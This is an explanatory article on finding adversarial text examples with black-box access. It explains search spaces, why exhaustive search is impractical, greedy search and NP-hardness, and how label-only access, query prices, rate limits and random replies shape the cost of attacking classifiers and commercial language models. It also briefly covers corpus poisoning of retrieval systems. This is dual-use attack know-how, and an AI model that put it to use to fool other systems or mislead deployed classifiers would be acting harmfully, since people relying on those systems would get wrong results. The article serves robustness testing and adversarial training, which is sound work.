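# Searching for adversarial text examples with black-box access: why exhaustive search is impractical and how greedy search under constraints replaces it

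## Adversarial text examples and black-box access

An adversarial example is an input changed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer, although the correct answer for a human reader stays the same. In text, the change is usually small, such as a synonym, a different word ending, or a misspelling. Most research concerns text classification, where a model gives each text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Someone who has a copy of the model can use its internals to work out which changes will mislead it most. Someone who can only send it texts and read its replies has black-box access, and has to search by trial. There are far more possible changes than anyone can try, so most searches are greedy, which means they make the most helpful single change they can find, keep it, and look for the next.

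*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a sentiment classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The classifier rated the review "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% probability. It rated the review as negative with 100% probability when "spotless" replaced "perfect", although a reader takes both versions as praise.

The definition requires the correct answer to stay the same, and preserving a passage's meaning usually but not always ensures this. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a hypothetical classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning of a passage but changes its correct label, so the classifier is right to change its answer.

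### Why researchers look for them

One reason to search for adversarial examples is to measure how often a model stays correct when someone is trying to fool it, which accuracy on ordinary test texts doesn't show. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, the attack that produced the "spotless" review. The paper's BERT classifier labelled 86.0% of sentence-length film reviews correctly, but only 11.5% after TextFooler had changed them.

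Random changes to a text are a milder test than a deliberate search for the most damaging ones. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) reports how 41 models coped with random typos in 500 user requests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost 1.3 percentage points of accuracy, and other competitive models lost between 6.9 and 26. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that word-level changes to prompts reduced the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5, a larger commercial model, about as much as that of open-weight models. Neither study looked for the worst change to each text, so accuracy under a deliberate search could be far lower than they report. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) is an example of a deliberate test on larger models, with adversarial texts aimed at GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B on four classification tasks.

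The other reason to generate adversarial examples is to train on them. In adversarial training, developers generate examples against the current model, keep the original correct labels, and train on the result. The method came from image classification. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reports that it cut a digit classifier's error rate on adversarial images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same size left the error rate above 86%, so the benefit came from choosing harmful changes, not from variety alone.

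In text the gains have been more modest. When Jin and colleagues retrained BERT with TextFooler's examples added, its accuracy on attacked film reviews rose only from 11.5% to 18.7%. Morris and colleagues got a larger effect on an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads a text word by word. Its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 2.2% to 29.6%, but its accuracy on unchanged texts fell from 77.3% to 61.9%. The retrained LSTM also did better against two attacks not used in its training, and worse against two others. These results support little more than the claim in a more recent overview, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), that adversarial training strengthens a model against the types of attack used in training.

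Adversarial training also needs many examples, and new ones as the model changes, so a slow search is of little use for it even if its results are good.

### The four parts of an attack

TextAttack (Morris et al.) is a Python library that builds attacks on text from four interchangeable parts: a goal function, a transformation, a set of constraints and a search method.

The goal function determines from the attacked model's output whether the attack has succeeded. An untargeted attack on a classifier succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs one particular wrong label. With only two labels, the two goals are the same. Other tasks have other goals. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, a survey by Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), takes its running example from machine translation, where the goal was to get a wrong temperature into the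 output. Changing "100°F" to "102°F" in an English cry for help made the model write "22°C" in the German translation.

The transformation is the rule that proposes changes. TextFooler replaces a word with one of its neighbours in an embedding space, where each word's position is a list of numbers. The version TextFooler uses places synonyms close together and antonyms far apart. Other transformations replace words with synonyms from a thesaurus, swap neighbouring letters, or substitute characters that look alike.

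Constraints are the tests that a changed text must pass to count as a candidate. TextFooler requires the new word to be close enough to the old one in the embedding space and to be the same part of speech, and it requires the whole text to stay similar according to a separate model that compares sentences. TextAttack's documentation demonstrates how easy it is to change a model's answer without such tests. In its example, the transformation replaces any word with "banana", and the only constraints forbid changing the same word twice or changing very common words such as "the". Against a BERT classifier of news topics, the attack succeeded on eight out of ten articles. A business story that began "Fears for T N pension after talks" became "Fears for T N banana after banana", and the classifier relabeled it as world news.

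The last part of an attack, the search method, decides which changes to try, in what order, and which to keep. The TextAttack paper sorts sixteen published attacks by their parts, and eleven of them use some form of greedy search. Separating the parts helps researchers compare search methods fairly. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) complain in *Searching for a Search Method* that researchers who proposed a new search method often altered the transformation or the constraints as well, so a higher success rate could come from a better search or merely from looser rules about which changes are allowed.

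### The search space and the scoring function

The transformation and the constraints together fix the search space, the set of all texts that a search may consider for one original text. Yoo and colleagues write it as

$$S(x) = \{\,T(x) : C_j(x, T(x)) \text{ holds for every } j = 1, \dots, m\,\}$$

Here $x$ is the original text, $T(x)$ is any text that the transformation can produce from $x$ through one or more replacements, and $C_1, \dots, C_m$ are the constraints. Each constraint compares the new text with the original and returns true or false.

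For the earlier five-word review, a thesaurus might list "spotless", "flawless" and "perfectly" as replacements for "perfect", and "acting" for "performance". A part-of-speech constraint rules out the adverb "perfectly". Counting the original words, this leaves three options for "perfect" and two for "performance", or six combinations. One of these is the original review, so $S(x)$ contains five texts. Real reviews are longer and real thesauruses list more synonyms, so the space grows very quickly.

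Nothing in the formula refers to the attacked model. $S(x)$ contains the texts that would fool the model along with those that would not, and the search has to tell them apart by querying, that is, by sending a text to the model and reading the reply. A goal function alone gives poor guidance here, because it returns "no" for every text until the moment it returns "yes". Searches therefore use a scoring function that also registers partial progress. For untargeted attacks on a classifier, Yoo and colleagues use

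$$\text{score}(x') = 1 - F_y(x')$$

where $x'$ is a candidate text, $y$ is the correct label of the original, and $F_y(x')$ is the probability that the model gives to that label. The "perfect" review had a score of 0.01, and the "spotless" review a score of about 1. A synonym that lifted the score to 0.3 would leave the label at "positive", but it would be a change worth keeping while the search tried another word.

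A high score doesn't always mean the model chose the wrong label. With two labels, the model is wrong whenever the score exceeds 0.5. With four, as in news classification, a score of 0.6 means the correct label has a probability of 0.4, and the model still answers correctly if the other three labels have 0.2 each. An error is certain only above 0.75, because some other label must then have a higher probability than the correct one.

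The scoring function also assumes that no change in the search space can alter the correct answer, since it uses the original's label $y$ for every candidate. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example "this was a good movie". If a search replaces "good" with "bad", the score rises sharply even though the model is right. Only the constraints prevent the search from counting such changes as successes.

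### Why words are harder to change than pixels

Adversarial examples first drew wide attention in image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a network misclassify an image by adding a hardly perceptible pattern, which they computed by maximizing the network's prediction error. A year later Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the computation to a single step:

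$$\eta = \epsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The loss $J$ measures how wrong the model's output is for an image $x$ with correct label $y$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. For each pixel, the gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The formula keeps only this direction and moves every pixel by the same tiny amount $\epsilon$. In the best-known demonstration, $\epsilon$ was 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. These steps add up across pixels. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the output shifts by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves by more than $\epsilon$.

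Text does not allow this. A model turns each word into a list of numbers, and a gradient exists there too, but a small step from the numbers for "perfect" does not land on any word. The nearest available change is a different word, which may shift the model's output a great deal or hardly at all. Readers can also see the change. Morris and colleagues show a BERT classifier switching from negative to positive when "film" becomes "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd". This edit is about as slight as one can be, yet anyone comparing the two versions can see it. A limit on $\epsilon$ largely keeps the correct answer fixed for images, but text needs constraints on meaning and grammar, which are harder to state and to check.

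Gradients still help in searching text if the searcher can compute them. HotFlip (Ebrahimi et al.) estimates the effect of every possible single-character swap from one run of the model and one gradient computation. Without the gradient, a searcher would have to query the model once per swap, or 13,800 times for a 200-character text with a 70-symbol alphabet. The estimate assumes that the loss is linear near the current text and that each change is independent of the others. Roth and colleagues think both assumptions are probably false in most cases, though searches that rely on the estimate usually succeed anyway.

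### Kinds of access

Computing a gradient requires the model's weights. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "white-box" only for attacks with full knowledge of a system, and says these are studied mainly to test systems against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system beyond what its ordinary interface returns. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture but not its weights.

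Attacks depend on what the model's interface returns, and papers use "black-box" for different levels of access. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, which works on images, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) used the term for an attacker who receives the probability of every label (score access). TextFooler also needs score access, since it ranks words and replacements by how far they move the model's probabilities. Some services return probabilities for only the top few labels, which Ilyas and colleagues treat as a separate, more restricted setting.

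With label-only access, the model returns only its chosen label, so the searcher can no longer compute the score. If "flawless" lowered the probability of "positive" from 99% to 70%, a searcher with score access would see that the change had helped, while a searcher with only labels would see "positive" both times. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020) explain in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* that the quantity to optimize becomes discontinuous, flat almost everywhere with a sudden jump where the label changes. Label-only access may nevertheless be the more realistic case, since Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write in *LBA* that most real-world interfaces give no confidence scores. Results obtained with score access, which include most of the classic ones, therefore describe a searcher with more information than many outsiders would have.

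A searcher can also try to get around the restriction by training a substitute model, attacking it with full access, and sending the resulting examples to the real target. This requires a training run, and it works only if examples that fool the substitute also fool the target.

### Existence, discovery and validity

Reports of a successful or failed attack can conflate three separate questions. One is whether $S(x)$ contains any text that the model gets wrong. The answer depends on the model, the transformation and the constraints, not on who is searching or what the interface returns, and loosening a single threshold can change it.

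Whether a search finds an adversarial example within its query budget (the maximum number of queries allowed per original text) also depends on the search method and the kind of access. A failed search does not prove that none exists, because it may have stopped too early or followed the wrong path.

The attacked model's output cannot show whether the text a search finds is valid, meaning that a human reader would still give it the original label. TextFooler changed a reviewer's praise for "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and a BERT classifier changed its answer from positive to negative. The software counts this as a success, though many readers would also call the new text negative. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) separates validity from naturalness, which concerns whether readers suspect that someone has altered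 the text. When TextFooler replaced "great" with "gargantuan" in praise of a film's character interaction, the result was still positive, but hardly anyone would write "gargantuan character interaction".

Jin and colleagues checked validity by having human judges label 100 film-review examples, both in their original form and after they were changed to fool an LSTM. The two labels matched 92% of the time. Some of the remaining 8% may come from sentences that were already ambiguous, since people do not always agree about unaltered reviews either.

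## How many candidate texts there are

The review "Perfect performance by the actor" had only five texts in its search space, so an attacker could have tried them all. Exhaustive search sends every text in the search space to the attacked model, so it is certain to find an adversarial example if the space contains one. It needs no scoring function and works even when the model returns only labels. However, it can need many queries, because the number of texts multiplies with each word that can change.

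### Counting the combinations

Suppose a text has $W$ words and each word has $T$ substitutes. Every position then has $T+1$ options: the original word and its $T$ substitutes. If the choice at one position does not restrict the choice at another, the options multiply, so two words give $(T+1)^2$ combinations and $W$ words give $(T+1)^W$. One of these combinations is the original text, which leaves

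$$N = (T+1)^W - 1$$

candidates. Yoo and colleagues use this formula to explain why the space is "far too large for an exhaustive search".

A 20-word text with 10 substitutes per word has $11^{20} - 1$ candidates, or about $6.7 \times 10^{20}$. At 1,000 queries a second, trying them all would take about 21 billion years, longer than the age of the universe. A million machines at that speed would still need 21,000 years, and each additional word would multiply the time by 11.

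Real words have different numbers of substitutes. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, therefore write the size of the space as a product over the positions where a word can change. In the same notation, with $T_i$ substitutes for word $i$, the number of candidates is

$$N = \prod_{i=1}^{W} (T_i + 1) - 1$$

This gives $3 \times 2 - 1 = 5$ for the "perfect" review. A word without substitutes contributes a factor of 1, so it adds no candidates. The count also depends on what the attack treats as a word. *Expanding Scope* (Liu, Cai and Qi, 2023) applies the same formula to Chinese, which has no spaces between words, so software first has to divide each sentence into units that the attack can replace.

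Both formulas assume that each position has a fixed list of substitutes and changes at most once. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) adapted an earlier attack that met neither assumption. That attack recomputed the lists after every change, so one replacement could permit or forbid others. It could also replace the same word repeatedly, and the meaning could drift a little each time. When Jia and colleagues linked every word in a 50,000-word vocabulary to its neighbours, and those to their own neighbours, 19,122 words ended up in a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". They therefore drew up each list from the original sentence and ruled out repeated replacement.

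Constraints on the whole text, such as a minimum similarity to the original sentence, leave fewer candidates than the formulas give. The searcher's own software checks these constraints, so rejecting a text uses no queries. But even if a constraint removed 99.9% of the candidates for the 20-word text, trying the rest would take 21 million years.

### Sizes in practice

Ten substitutes per word is a round number for illustration. Jia and colleagues counted the variants that a realistic set of rules permits for film reviews from IMDB, an online film database. Each word could have at most eight substitutes, which were its nearest neighbours within a fixed distance in the kind of embedding space that TextFooler uses. A language model filtered out replacements that made the text much less probable.

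Under these rules, the median review had $10^{31}$ variants, and the largest number for any review was $10^{271}$. The median is about what 32 words with the full eight substitutes each would produce. Many IMDB reviews are much longer than that, but 24,389 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary had no neighbours and so could not be replaced.

There were too many permitted variants for Jia and colleagues to try them all, so they could not directly measure each model's robust accuracy, the share of test reviews for which the model labels every permitted variant correctly. Instead, they calculated an upper limit from a search for errors and a lower limit from a mathematical proof about the model.

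The number of candidates is far larger when the attacker doesn't have to preserve the meaning of an existing text. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) studies attacks on search systems that find passages relevant to a user's question. The attacker adds a passage to the collection so that the system will return it for as many questions as possible. The passage can consist of any tokens, which are the words and word fragments that a language model reads. With a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens, there are about $10^{135}$ possible passages of 30 tokens. By comparison, a 30-word text with ten substitutes per word has about $10^{31}$ variants. Restricting the choice to synonyms removes nearly all of the possibilities but still leaves far too many to try.

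### Limiting the number of changed words

Attacks often limit how many words they may change, partly so that the text stays close to the original. The limit also makes the search space smaller. To count the texts with exactly $j$ changed words, first choose which $j$ of the $W$ positions to change, which is possible in $\binom{W}{j}$ ways. Each of those positions then has $T$ substitutes, giving $T^j$ combinations. With at most $k$ changes, the total is

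$$N_k = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \binom{W}{j} T^j$$

Setting $k = W$ removes the limit and gives $(T+1)^W - 1$ again.

The table shows the results for ten substitutes per word, with the time needed at 1,000 queries a second.

| Most words changed | 20-word text | 200-word text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 (0.2 seconds) | 2,000 (2 seconds) |
| 2 | 19,200 (19 seconds) | 1,992,000 (33 minutes) |
| 3 | 1,159,200 (19 minutes) | 1.3 billion (15 days) |
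| 4 | 49.6 million (14 hours) | 648 billion (21 years) |
| 5 | 1.6 billion (19 days) | 2.5 × 10^14 (8,100 years) |
| No limit | 6.7 × 10^20 (21 billion years) | 1.9 × 10^208 (6 × 10^197 years) |

For the 20-word text, a limit of three changes reduces the search from billions of years to 19 minutes. For a 200-word text, there are many more ways to choose the three positions, so the same limit leaves about 1.3 billion candidates, which take 15 days to query. That might be acceptable for one important text, but not for the thousands of texts in a typical test set.

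Yang and colleagues prove more generally that, for any fixed limit $r$ on the number of changes, the number of candidates grows no faster than $(nv)^r$, where $n$ is the length of the text and $v$ is the largest number of options at any position. Exhaustive search then takes polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the text's length. Polynomial time can still be very long. If a text is ten times as long, it has roughly a thousand times as many candidates with three changes, and more than a hundred thousand times as many with five.

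The limit also has to be high enough to include the adversarial examples. Yang and colleagues fooled a BERT classifier on more than 89.7% of IMDB reviews by changing 4.5 words on average. A limit of three would exclude many of these examples, but a limit of five leaves too many candidates to search for a 200-word review. Some attacks limit the percentage of changed words instead, which allows far more candidates for long texts. A 10% limit allows two changes in a 20-word text, which gives 19,200 candidates, and 20 changes in a 200-word text, which gives about $1.6 \times 10^{47}$.

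Counting works the same way for misspellings. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) count 2,951 possible variants of "you 've seen them a million times ." when up to three letters may change to a nearby letter on the keyboard. The sentence has 26 letters, and the formula gives this number with one possible replacement per letter. Two possible replacements per letter would give 22,152 variants, and allowing up to six typos with one possible replacement per letter would give 313,911. Trying every variant is therefore practical for a short sentence with a few typos.

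### Why no method is fast on every text

A search can be fast even when the search space is large. Finding a name in a sorted list of a billion names takes about 30 comparisons, because each comparison rules out half of those remaining. A similarly fast search for adversarial examples would have to rule out huge numbers of texts without trying them.

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, prove that choosing the best substitutions is NP-hard, even for some convex classifiers. If a problem is NP-hard, a polynomial-time method for solving it would also provide one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. The problem in the proof is to find

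$$\mathbf{l}^* = \underset{\|\mathbf{l}\|_0 \le m}{\arg\max}\; C_y\big(V(T_{\mathbf{l}}(\mathbf{x}))\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{l}$ lists the choice made at each position of the text $\mathbf{x}$, where 0 means keeping the original word, and $T_{\mathbf{l}}(\mathbf{x})$ is the resulting text. The number of changed words, $\|\mathbf{l}\|_0$, can be at most $m$. The function $V$ turns the words into numbers, and $C_y$ is the model's score for the label the attacker wants.

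The proof starts from subset sum, a well-known hard problem. Given a list of numbers and a target, the task is to decide whether some of the numbers add up to exactly the target. Take the numbers 4, 7, 9 and 14 and the target 18. To turn this into an attack on a text, imagine four words that the classifier converts to these four numbers. Each word has one substitute, which the classifier converts to 0. Keeping a word includes its number in the sum, and replacing the word leaves the number out. The classifier then calculates the squared distance between the sum and the target:

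$$d = (\text{sum} - 18)^2$$

The attacker wants to make $d$ as small as possible. The original text has a sum of 34, so $d = 256$. Replacing the second and third words leaves $4 + 14 = 18$, and $d$ falls to 0. If the target were 19, no selection would reach it. The closest sums would be 18 and 20, so the smallest possible $d$ would be 1.

A method that always finds the smallest $d$ therefore also solves subset sum: the answer is "yes" if the smallest $d$ is 0 and "no" otherwise. If the method were fast for every text and classifier, subset sum would be easy too. (The printed proof asks for the largest distance, but its stated aim is the closest match to the target, which requires the smallest.)

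The classifier in this argument is very simple. Its squared distance is convex, or bowl-shaped, so if the numbers could vary smoothly, moving downhill would lead to the lowest point. The search is hard because the attacker must either keep a word or replace it, with nothing in between. The argument holds even if the attacker knows the classifier's exact formula, so access to the model's weights would not remove the difficulty.

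An attacker usually needs only one text that the model gets wrong, but finding any such text can be as hard as finding the best one. If the classifier gives the wrong label only when $d = 0$, finding an adversarial example means solving subset sum. This argument requires the permitted number of changes to grow with the length of the text. Yang and colleagues showed that exhaustive search takes polynomial time when that number is fixed.

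Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, relate word substitution to another NP-hard problem, that of choosing the best set of items from several groups when each group may supply only a limited number. In an attack on text, the substitutes for each word form a group, and the attacker may take at most one from each. Although the problem is hard in general, they enumerated every variant of one film-review sentence to see how close their own search came to the best answer.

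### What hardness means for an ordinary review

If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, NP-hardness rules out a method that is fast for every text and classifier. This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that any particular review is hard to attack. Subset sum, for example, is easy when the numbers are small, because a program can keep a list of all the sums it has reached so far. Trained classifiers are also very different from the one in the proof, which gives no sign of an error except at an exact match.

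Experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that ordinary reviews are often easy to attack deliberately, even though most random changes don't fool the model. Their search fooled BERT on most IMDB reviews, but for more than 90% of the reviews, BERT had over a 90% chance of classifying a randomly chosen variant correctly. Adversarial examples were spread widely through the search space but made up a small share of it.

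Estimating that share doesn't require an exhaustive search. Yang and colleagues draw $N$ variants at random and count how many the model labels correctly. To be within $\epsilon$ of the true share with probability at least $1 - \delta$, it is enough that

$$N > \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2} \ln \frac{2}{\delta}$$

This formula does not depend on the size of the search space. An estimate from 738 random variants has a 95% probability of being within five percentage points of the true value, whether the space holds a million texts or $10^{31}$.

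However, such a sample can easily miss every adversarial example. If one variant in a million fools the model, 738 random variants will almost certainly include none of them, even though a space of $10^{31}$ texts would contain $10^{25}$ adversarial examples for a deliberate search to find. This is one reason random changes are a milder test.

### Trying every single-word change

Exhaustive search is practical when only one word may change, because there are then only $W \times T$ candidates, or 200 for the 20-word text and 2,000 for the 200-word text. If none of them changes the model's answer, the attacker knows that no permitted one-word change will work.

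Changing one word is often enough to fool a classifier. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, ran TextFooler against a BERT classifier of film reviews. The attack succeeded on 72.4% of the reviews, and 49.2% of the adversarial examples it found differed from the original by a single word, so changing one word was enough for more than a third of the reviews.

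Xu and colleagues also wanted to know how vulnerable a classifier is to every word in its vocabulary, not only to synonyms. For each word, they defined its flip capability as the share of correctly classified sentences whose label changes when the word replaces some other word in the sentence. Measuring this exactly means putting every vocabulary word in every position of every sentence. For one 30-word sentence and a vocabulary of 30,000, that takes 900,000 queries, or 15 minutes at 1,000 a second. For a dataset of 10,000 such sentences it takes

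$$10{,}000 \times 30 \times 30{,}000 = 9 \text{ billion}$$

queries, or about 104 days. The number of texts has grown only in proportion to the size of the dataset, with no combinations of changes at all, but it is already too large for routine use.

Xu and colleagues therefore developed the efficient upper bound algorithm (EUBA), which produces an estimate within a limited time. For each sentence, it masks one word at a time and uses the model's gradient to predict how each vocabulary word would affect the probability of the correct label in that position. A 30-word sentence needs only 30 of these calculations to cover all 900,000 replacements. EUBA then tests the replacements on the model, starting with the most promising, and stops after a set number of failures in a row. In a second round, it tries words that have already changed the labels of many other sentences in the same class, and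 stops by the same rule.

Because EUBA skips most of the replacements, it can miss some that would change the label. It can therefore underestimate each word's flip capability and overestimate the classifier's robustness, but never the reverse. Allowing more failures before stopping brings both estimates closer to the exact values, but takes longer. EUBA also needs gradients, so someone with only black-box access cannot use it.

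To check the estimate, Xu and colleagues also ran the exhaustive version on two BERT classifiers, one for news topics and one for film reviews. On a single Nvidia V100, a data-center processor, it took 197 hours for the news classifier (720 seconds per article) and 115 hours for the film-review classifier (415 seconds per review), or roughly 2,000 candidate texts a second. The speed of 1,000 queries a second in the earlier examples is therefore reasonable for a small model on the searcher's own hardware.

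In the exhaustive run, 95% of the words in the vocabulary could each change the label of at least 6.5% of the news articles and 12.4% of the film reviews. The most effective 0.1% of words could change the label of as many as 38.7% of the news articles and 49.4% of the reviews. These figures include every changed label, even if the new sentence made no sense or had a different meaning. The share of sentences with a valid one-word adversarial example could therefore be much lower.

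## What a query returns and what it costs

Trying every one-word change to a 20-word text takes 200 queries, whether the model returns probabilities or only labels. But if none of the changes fools the model, a searcher who sees probabilities has learned far more than one who sees only labels.

Suppose that only one combination of three changes would fool the model, and that the effects of changes add up. The original text has a score of 0.05, and each of the three changes raises it by 0.16. With score access, the searcher learns from the 200 single-change queries which three changes help, and combines them in query 201 for a score of 0.53. With label-only access, the model returns the same correct label for all 200 of those texts and for the 19,000 texts with two changes. The searcher must then try the 1,140,000 texts with three changes, and on average finds the right one about halfway through,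 after about 589,000 queries in total. In real models the effects don't always add up, so even a searcher with scores may need many more than 201 queries.

A searcher learns more from labels once the model is already wrong. Label-only searches therefore commonly start by replacing random words until the label flips, as Guo and colleagues do, and then put original words back. Each label then shows whether the model is still wrong without a particular replacement.

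### Which providers return probabilities

A large language model can act as a classifier if the prompt asks it to answer "positive" or "negative". Its score then comes from the probability of the token it outputs. Services that offer these probabilities return them as logarithms, called logprobs. A logprob of −0.05 means a probability of about 95%.

The largest providers now return logprobs for few of their newer models. Google introduced them for its Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). In 2026 a developer asked on Google's forum why logprobs requests that had worked until that day were failing (*Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*). J_Kvt later asked whether the missing support was a bug (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). The reply was that it was intended and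 that Gemini 3 models no longer return logprobs.

Developers can call Anthropic's Claude models through the OpenAI SDK, but Anthropic's Chinese-language guide to this interface, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the logprobs setting as ignored.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for logprobs unless they have switched off the model's reasoning. Developers can do this with the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Even with reasoning off, logprobs may be incomplete. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users of the older GPT-5.2 reported that they received the chosen token's probability but got an error when they asked for two or more alternatives.

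An untargeted attack needs only the probability of the token the model chose. Until the attack succeeds, that token is the correct label, so its probability is the $F_y(x')$ in the scoring function. A targeted attack with more than two labels also needs the probability of a label the model did not choose.

### What the search spaces cost

In early November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-6 Luna at \$0.10 per million input tokens and \$0.50 per million output tokens. At those prices, a query with 900 input tokens and a 20-token reply costs \$0.0001. The input could hold a 200-word review with detailed instructions. A short sentence with a brief prompt might cost an eighth as much. The longer query would cost \$0.008, or 80 times as much, with GPT-6.2 Astra, which a later edition of *Flagship models* listed at \$8 per million input tokens and \$40 per million output tokens. Any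 reasoning before the answer would add to these costs.

The table applies both prices to four search spaces with ten substitutes per word.

| Search space | Queries | At \$0.0001 each | At \$0.008 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words, one change | 2,000 | \$0.20 | \$16 |
| 20 words, up to three changes | 1,159,200 | \$116 | \$9,274 |
| 200 words, up to three changes | 1.3 billion | \$131,500 | \$10.5 million |
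| 20 words, no limit | 6.7 × 10^20 | \$7 × 10^16 | \$5 × 10^18 |

Whether exhaustive search is impractical depends on the length of the text, the limit on changes and the price of a query. A company could test every permitted combination of three changes to one important sentence for \$116. The same test on a 200-word text would cost over a thousand times as much, a larger increase than switching from OpenAI's cheapest GPT-6 model to GPT-6.2 Astra. Without a limit on changes, exhaustively searching the 20-word text would still cost \$67 million even if queries became a billion times cheaper.

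A search that needs a thousand queries is cheap by comparison. *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (Li and Yang, 2022) estimated that one adversarial example cost \$0.50 to \$1 at Google Cloud's prices for text analysis, assuming 1,000 queries of 500 characters each. At \$0.0001 per query, the same 1,000 queries would cost \$0.10.

### Waiting and rate limits

Providers also limit how fast a customer can send queries. For GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's *Compare models* lists limits of 1, 4 or 40 million tokens a minute, depending on the customer's account tier. At 1,000 tokens per query, the lowest limit allows 1,000 queries a minute and the highest allows 40,000. Searching the three-change space of the 20-word text would take 19 hours at the lowest limit and 29 minutes at the highest. For the 200-word text, the search would take two and a half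 years at the lowest limit and 23 days at the highest.

How long a search takes also depends on how many queries it can send at once. In an exhaustive search, no query depends on an earlier reply, so the search can use the discounts that OpenAI gives on some models for background requests, which are 30% for a wait of up to two hours and 40% for up to eight. The larger discount would cut the \$131,500 search to about \$79,000. A greedy search must find which change helped most before it can try the next one. If it ranked the words in one batch of queries and used another batch for each of five changes, with an eight-hour wait per batch, a single text could take two days.

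A provider may also notice a long run of nearly identical inputs and block the sender.

### When the same text gets different answers

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so they can answer the same text differently each time. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and developers who want repeatable replies have often set it to 0. Many recent models do not allow this. OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature setting whenever reasoning is on, and Anthropic says that Claude 4.7 and later models reject any value below 1.

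With varying replies, a searcher cannot tell from one query whether a change helped. Suppose the model labels the original text correctly on a share $p_1$ of occasions and the changed text on a share $p_2$. If the searcher sees only labels, each reply is like one toss of a weighted coin. For the difference between the shares to be twice its standard error (the typical size of a chance error), the number of queries needed for each text is about

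$$n \approx \frac{4\,\big[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Confirming a fall from 90% to 70% takes 30 queries per text, while confirming a fall to 85% takes 348. Testing all 200 single-word changes to a 20-word text for the smaller fall would take about 70,000 queries, which would cost \$7 at the lower price and \$557 at the higher one.

Even then, if none of the 200 changes had any real effect, four or five would appear to help by two standard errors or more, purely by chance. Greedy search keeps the change with the best measured result, so it is especially likely to keep one of these. Retesting the few best changes with fresh queries removes most of these errors and adds little to the total number of queries.

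A search can also report false successes when the model's replies to the same text vary. If a model answers correctly 99% of the time, whichever variant of a text it receives, a search that stops at the first wrong answer will almost certainly stop within 1,000 queries, even though its changes had no effect. The searcher should therefore send both the original and the supposed adversarial example several more times, and count a success only if the model errs clearly more often on the changed text.

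If a model returns only labels and its replies vary randomly, a searcher can estimate its score for a text by submitting that text repeatedly. The share of "positive" replies estimates the probability that a score would have shown directly. If the true probability is 90%, 100 queries will usually put the estimate within six percentage points. Each approximate score therefore takes many queries instead of one.

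### How papers count queries

Papers on attacks measure the effort of a search in queries, and usually report the average number per text. Yoo and colleagues also use the number of queries to approximate running time, although it leaves out the time the searcher's own computer spends checking constraints. The averages are hard to compare across papers because authors do not all count the same things.

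Query counts can differ in whether they include the queries a search makes before it changes the text. TextFooler first ranks the words by deleting each in turn and measuring how much the score changes, which takes one query per word. When Li and Yang ran it against a BERT classifier of IMDB reviews, it used an average of 1,134 queries per review. The reviews averaged 215 words, so ranking took roughly a fifth of the queries, and a count without ranking would be about 920 for the same attack. Label-only searches also use queries at the start, when they try random replacements until the label first flips.

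Ranking words by the model's gradient removes almost all of the ranking queries from the count. In tests by Yoo and colleagues on a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews, a greedy search that ranked words by deletion used 189 queries on average and succeeded on 33.7% of texts. With a gradient ranking, it used 55 and succeeded on 33.2%. The second search used less than a third as many queries, but someone with only black-box access could not run it.

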